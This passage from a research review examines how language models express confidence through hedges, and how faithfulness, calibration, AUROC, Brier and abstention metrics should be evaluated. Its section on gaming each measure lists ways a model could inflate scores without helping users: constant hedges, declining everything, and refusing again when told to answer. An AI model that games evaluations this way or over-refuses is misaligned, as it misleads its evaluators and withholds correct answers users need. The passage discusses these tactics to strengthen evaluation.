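The experiment had 5,151 participants. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of five kinds of indicator or none:

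- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons together with wording that suggested high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

At first, people shown a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those shown a low-confidence one. The average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The indicator was unrelated to whether the answer was right, but it affected ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, even though some of the errors were serious, including a starting dose of a drug that was five times too high.

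The type of indicator made little difference to trust, which was highest with plain labels and lowest with percentages, although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred percentages. These comparisons are hard to interpret because they combine high-confidence and low-confidence versions. A very effective indicator would raise trust in the high-confidence version and lower it in the low-confidence version, so average trust could be the same as with no indicator. Comparing trust between the two versions is a better test of whether people use the information.

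Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the differences between types of indicator were no longer significant, while correctness had a very large effect. Indicators are meant to help people who don't yet know whether an answer is right, so this result doesn't mean that they failed. It does suggest that an indicator does little to protect a chatbot's reputation once users discover an error.

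Trust fell more after a high-confidence indicator than after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. But people shown high confidence may have started with more trust, so their trust could have fallen more even if both groups ended at the same level.

Only the last type of indicator included anything like a hedge in the answer. In its low-confidence version, the plant-care answer ended with a note that few sources gave the same instructions and a suggestion to check elsewhere. People rated this type highest for giving enough information to judge the answer, at 3.50 out of 5 compared with 3.34 for the bubble. The wording always appeared with source icons, so the experiment can't isolate the hedge's effect. It also measured only what people said about the answers, since participants had no decision to make.

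### What raters preferred

In comparisons, human raters preferred answers from two of the methods for making hedges more faithful. They chose answers written with MetaFaith prompts 83% of the time, and answers from the 2026 reinforcement learning method about 96% of the time. Neither study tested whether people prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

For MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues gave raters 120 questions, each with three possible answers from one version of an assistant and three from another. They asked raters which version better conveyed its own certainty or uncertainty in a "helpful, informative, and reliable" way, and told them not to let correctness or length affect their choice. According to the paper's abstract, MetaFaith beat "original generations", but these came from models that already had a simple instruction to hedge when uncertain. The raters were therefore comparing two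 versions that were both supposed to hedge.

Raters also saw three answers at once, which users normally don't. If an assistant names a different screenwriter each time and always sounds certain, a rater can see the problem, but a user who asks only once can't. The result is good evidence that the faithfulness score matches people's judgments about which wording fits a set of varying answers. It doesn't show that a user reading one answer would notice or benefit from the difference.

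Liu and colleagues compared answers from their 2026 method with those of a model trained by Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which uses a fixed scale of hedge phrases. Raters again saw three answers from each version and had to ignore whether the answers were correct. This time they also read a description of the user, such as a doctoral student checking facts for a publication.

| Criterion | Share of comparisons won |
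|---|---|
| Variety of hedges | 98% |
| Naturalness | 98% |
| Helpfulness | 95% |
| Fit with the user's situation | 96% |

The comparison favored the newer method on at least two of these criteria. The newer method's rewriting model can choose among several hedges and take account of the user, while the rival model had learned to repeat set phrases. Varied hedges aren't always better for readers, who can learn what one phrase means more easily than what a dozen mean. Helpfulness is the criterion closest to appropriate reliance, because raters judged whether the wording would help someone decide how far to rely on an answer. But these judgments were predictions, and the study did not measure what users did.

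### Why training can still discourage hedges

When raters compare answers without special instructions, they may prefer the ones that don't hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined the preference ratings that developers use to train models and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

Such a bias can easily reach the finished model. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answer raters will choose, then train the language model to score well. If raters tend to mark down "I'm not sure, but I think it was van Warmerdam", the reward model can learn to do the same, and training then favors dropping the hedge. Steyvers and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the gap between a model's confidence and the confidence its explanations convey. People like long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may produce explanations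 that are more convincing than the model's confidence justifies.

The bias is compatible with MetaFaith's 83% because the raters had different tasks. MetaFaith's raters judged how well each version expressed uncertainty, and both versions were meant to hedge. Ordinary preference raters choose the answer they like better. If one answer is plain and the other hedged, they may see the hedge as a weakness, especially if they don't know which answer is right.

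A useful experiment would ask raters to choose between plain and hedged versions of the same answers, without mentioning uncertainty, and report the results separately for right and wrong answers. If raters preferred the plain version even when the answer was wrong, training on their choices would reward the wording more likely to mislead users. The same raters could then answer the questions themselves using one version or the other, which would show whether they do better with the wording they prefer.

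### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Access to an AI can also change how readily people admit they don't know something. IBM Think reported in 2026 on experiments in which the psychologist Valerio Capraro and co-authors asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

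In the first experiment, people working alone declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined only 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2% of the time, yet access to the AI made people far more confident. People also declined fewer questions when the AI's advice appeared without their asking.

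People with AI advice declined to answer fewer questions, which would have been reasonable if the advice had usually been right, but it was almost always wrong. Small rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people more accurate and, in two experiments, more willing to decline, but those with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

The experiments did not test whether a hedge would have made people more willing to say "I don't know". The studies by Kim and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues could not test this either, because their participants had to choose an answer. A new experiment could test it by adding "I'm not sure" to some of the AI's advice about the films while still letting people decline to answer.

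## One set of answers scored by every measure

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions. On 60 of them its intrinsic confidence is 0.9, and 54 of those answers are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.3, and 12 are right. The model therefore gets 66 right and 34 wrong, and its confidence equals its accuracy at both levels.

The model could present these answers in four ways. It could state them all without hedging. It could put the same hedge on every answer, worded so that readers would give each one a 66% chance of being true. It could match its hedges to its confidence, using wording that readers take to mean a 90% chance of being true for the 60 answers and a 30% chance for the other 40. Or it could decline to answer those 40 questions and state the 60 answers without hedging.

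| How the model responds | Faithfulness | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Attempted accuracy | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything flatly | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 66% | 0 |
| Same hedge every time | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 66% | 0 |
| Matched hedges | 1.00 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 66% | 0 |
| Declines 40, states 60 flatly | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 90% | 12 of 66 |

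In the last row, the first four scores cover only the 60 answers the model gave. Its abstentions have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.82 and a phi of 0.62.

Some real models have AUROCs like those in the first two rows. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI physics and scanners, checked 5,460 free-text answers from four models and found that hedging predicted errors no better than chance.

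### The arithmetic

The faithfulness scores give both confidence levels equal weight. Flat wording has a decisiveness of 1, which is 0.1 too high for the confident answers and 0.7 too high for the doubtful ones. The two levels therefore score 0.9 and 0.3, which average to 0.60. The calibration error is 0.34, the gap between 1 and the model's accuracy of 0.66.

With the same hedge every time, the gaps are 0.24 and 0.36, so the two levels score 0.76 and 0.64 and average 0.70. Any constant hedge between 0.3 and 0.9 gets the same average, because moving it closer to one level moves it the same distance away from the other.

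Matched hedges have no gaps. For the AUROC, pairing each of the 66 right answers with each of the 34 wrong ones gives 2,244 pairs. The right answer has the stronger wording in 54 × 28 = 1,512 pairs and the weaker wording in 12 × 6 = 72. The two tie in the other 54 × 6 + 12 × 28 = 660. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,842/2,244, or 0.82.

When the model declines the 40 questions, it avoids 28 errors and withholds 12 right answers. Precision is 28/40 and recall is 28/34. Phi is (28 × 54 − 12 × 6)/√(40 × 60 × 34 × 66), or 1,440/2,321. The faithfulness score excludes the declined questions, and flat wording is off by 0.1 on the 60 remaining answers, so faithfulness is 0.90.

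The revised score cMFG\* gives the same results as equal weighting in the first three rows. It can't score the last row, because all 60 answers have the same confidence and cMFG\* averages over a range of confidence.

### When confident answers are often wrong

Now suppose that only 36 of the 60 confident answers are right, while the model's confidence stays at 0.9. This table compares the two versions of the model.

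| Measure | 54 of 60 right | 36 of 60 right |
|---|---|---|
| Matched hedges: faithfulness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matched hedges: calibration error | 0 | 0.18 |
| Matched hedges: AUROC | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Matched hedges: Brier score | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Declining the 40: attempted accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Declining the 40: precision | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Declining the 40: recall | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Declining the 40: phi | 0.62 | 0.29 |

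The calibration error comes from a gap of 0.3 on 60% of the answers. Faithfulness doesn't change, although a reader would now do better with "about even" on every answer, which would have a Brier score of 0.25. Precision doesn't change either, because the extra errors are all on questions the model answered.

Rewording can't satisfy both targets. If the model hedged the 60 answers at 60%, its calibration error would return to 0, but its faithfulness would fall to 0.85. Its AUROC would stay at 0.64 because the answers would still be ranked in the same order.

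The fall in AUROC depends on both how much the model knows and how well it judges its own answers, so AUROC values for models of different ability are hard to compare. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, and a ratio based on it that estimates how much of the available information is reflected in a model's confidence. Its tests use classification tasks, such as telling spoken from written text, and the method doesn't apply directly to open-ended questions about names and dates.

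### How a model could game each measure

A model, or the developer training it, can improve any one of these scores without making the hedges more useful.

| Measure | Way to improve the score | Result with the original 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Repeat one answer to each question every time and state it flatly | 1.00, with 34 answers wrong |
| Calibration error | Put a hedge equal to average accuracy on everything | 0 |
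| AUROC | Hedge any question that looks hard, whatever the answer | Up to 0.82 |
| Attempted accuracy | Answer only one safe question | 100%, with 65 right answers withheld |
| Precision of abstention | Decline one question it is sure to get wrong | 1.00, with a recall of 0.03 |
| Recall of abstention | Decline everything | 1.00, with a precision of 0.34 |
| Phi | Refuse again when told to answer | 0.88 instead of 0.62 |

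A developer can game the faithfulness score by changing a model's answers rather than its wording. A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question has an intrinsic confidence of 1, so stating that answer without hedging is perfectly faithful. This could also happen unintentionally. Yona and colleagues warn that standard post-training tends to concentrate a model on its most likely answers and make it more overconfident than the base model. A tester can check for this by measuring intrinsic confidence and accuracy before and after training.

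Calibration error can favor the constant hedge over the matched ones. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) proved that replacing a set of predictions with their average never raises the calibration measures then in use, and often lowers them. In a real sample, the number of right answers at each confidence level would vary by chance, so with 100 questions the matched hedges would have an average calibration error of about 0.04, and the constant hedge about 0.03. Hartline and colleagues designed a calibration measure that removes the incentive to average predictions. But a constant hedge at the right level is calibrated, so a sound calibration measure can't penalize it.

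Splitting the Brier score exposes the constant hedge more clearly:

Brier score = calibration part + accuracy × (1 − accuracy) − resolution

Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group of answers lies from the overall accuracy. For the matched hedges it is 0.6 × 0.24² + 0.4 × 0.36², or 0.086. For the constant hedge it is 0, because all the answers are in one group. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in real data. Three confidence signals had calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement among the model's answers had more than twice the resolution of its stated confidence. The calibration errors came from somewhat different sets of questions, so they are only roughly comparable.

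AUROC is harder to game, but a high value doesn't prove that the model is monitoring its own answers. In the invented example, matched hedges can't separate right from wrong answers within either group, so the whole 0.82 comes from separating the 60 questions from the 40. If the 40 questions had rare names, a model that hedged whenever it saw a rare name would get the same score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated a confidence score that depended only on the difficulty of the question. It had perfect calibration, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score would still help a reader decide which questions to look up, but it would assign the same confidence to "Harold Pinter" and "Alex van Warmerdam" as answers to who wrote *The Dress*.

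Attempted accuracy and precision can both look good for a model that abstains badly. When Pan and colleagues switched five models from the least cautious prompt to the most cautious one, attempted accuracy rose by roughly half on average. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was close to 1 for most models on most of their datasets, so the models rarely declined a question that had a good answer. But OpenAI's o1 declined only 66% of the questions it should have declined, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning declined 46%.

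Abstention also distorts the scores for wording. The model that declines 40 questions has a better Brier score than the model with matched hedges (0.10 against 0.14), but only because it skips the hard questions. On the 60 questions it answers, matched hedges would score 0.09. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids this by comparing confidence scores on the same candidate answers, including those a method would withhold. Scoring refusals as zero-confidence errors, as Tao and colleagues did, would also raise the abstaining model's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.93.

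### What a study with people would add

Matched hedges get the best scores for wording in the first table, but their effect depends on what readers do with the 40 doubtful answers. Readers who accept everything end up with 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, as they would with flat wording. Readers who ignore the doubtful answers keep 54 right and 6 wrong, as they would if the model had declined to give them. Readers who successfully look up all 40 end up with 94 right. The scores for the model's wording are the same in all three cases.

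In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, an AI system placed puzzle pieces that a person had described. People who saw only its ordinary messages accepted 78% of its wrong placements and couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. When the messages combined precise descriptions with accurately placed hedges, that rate fell by more than half, and people still accepted 74% of the right placements. Hedges based on the system's own uncertainty didn't have this benefit. Participants judged recorded turns, so even this study doesn't show how people would behave while working with the system.

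Scores for wording also leave out the reason for the doubt. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". A reader should clarify the question in the first case and look up the answer in the second, but both could get the same decisiveness score. Models seldom give the reason unprompted. When Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from their questions, only 27 of the 471 answers models attempted mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it. An experiment could give people the same answers with either a plain "probably" or the reason for the doubt, then record whether they accept the answer, look it up or clarify the question.

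### The smallest useful set

Five measures catch all of these failures.

| Measure | Failure it catches | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, scored on several sampled replies per question | Wording that doesn't match the model's own confidence | Repeated samples |
| Calibration error of the wording | Overconfidence that the model reports faithfully | Correct answers |
| AUROC of the wording | The same hedge on every answer | Correct answers |
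| Right and wrong answers, counted separately for answered and declined questions | Abstentions on questions the model would get right | Correct answers and forced answers |
| Readers' acceptance of right and wrong answers, counted separately | Hedges that people misread or ignore | Human readers |

Scoring several replies per question reveals hedges that depend only on the question. Suppose a model names Pinter in 30% of its replies and another writer in 5%, and expresses 30% confidence in both answers. The Pinter answer scores 1 for faithfulness, but the rarer answer scores 0.75.

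Calibration error and AUROC are both necessary and use the same data, so *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) report them together. A tester could instead split the Brier score into its parts. All three measures of wording also need numerical values for the hedges, which should come from human readers or from a judge model checked against human readers.

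The counts for answered and declined questions, reported with any second-pass refusals, give attempted accuracy, precision, recall and phi. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* proposes a combination that takes less work: a score that penalizes errors, the abstention rate, and a Brier or similar score on the answers given. But without forced answers, this combination can't show whether the model declined the right questions.

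These counts describe only one level of caution. A utility-error curve covers the others. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) finds that existing summaries could give misleading comparisons and proposes AUGRC, a single-number summary across cut-offs.

Drawing 20 more samples for each of the 100 questions in the example would add 2,000 replies, while the forced answers would add only 40. A tester without an answer key can still measure faithfulness, but can't use AUROC to detect a constant hedge. The tester should therefore also report the rank correlation between wording and intrinsic confidence.
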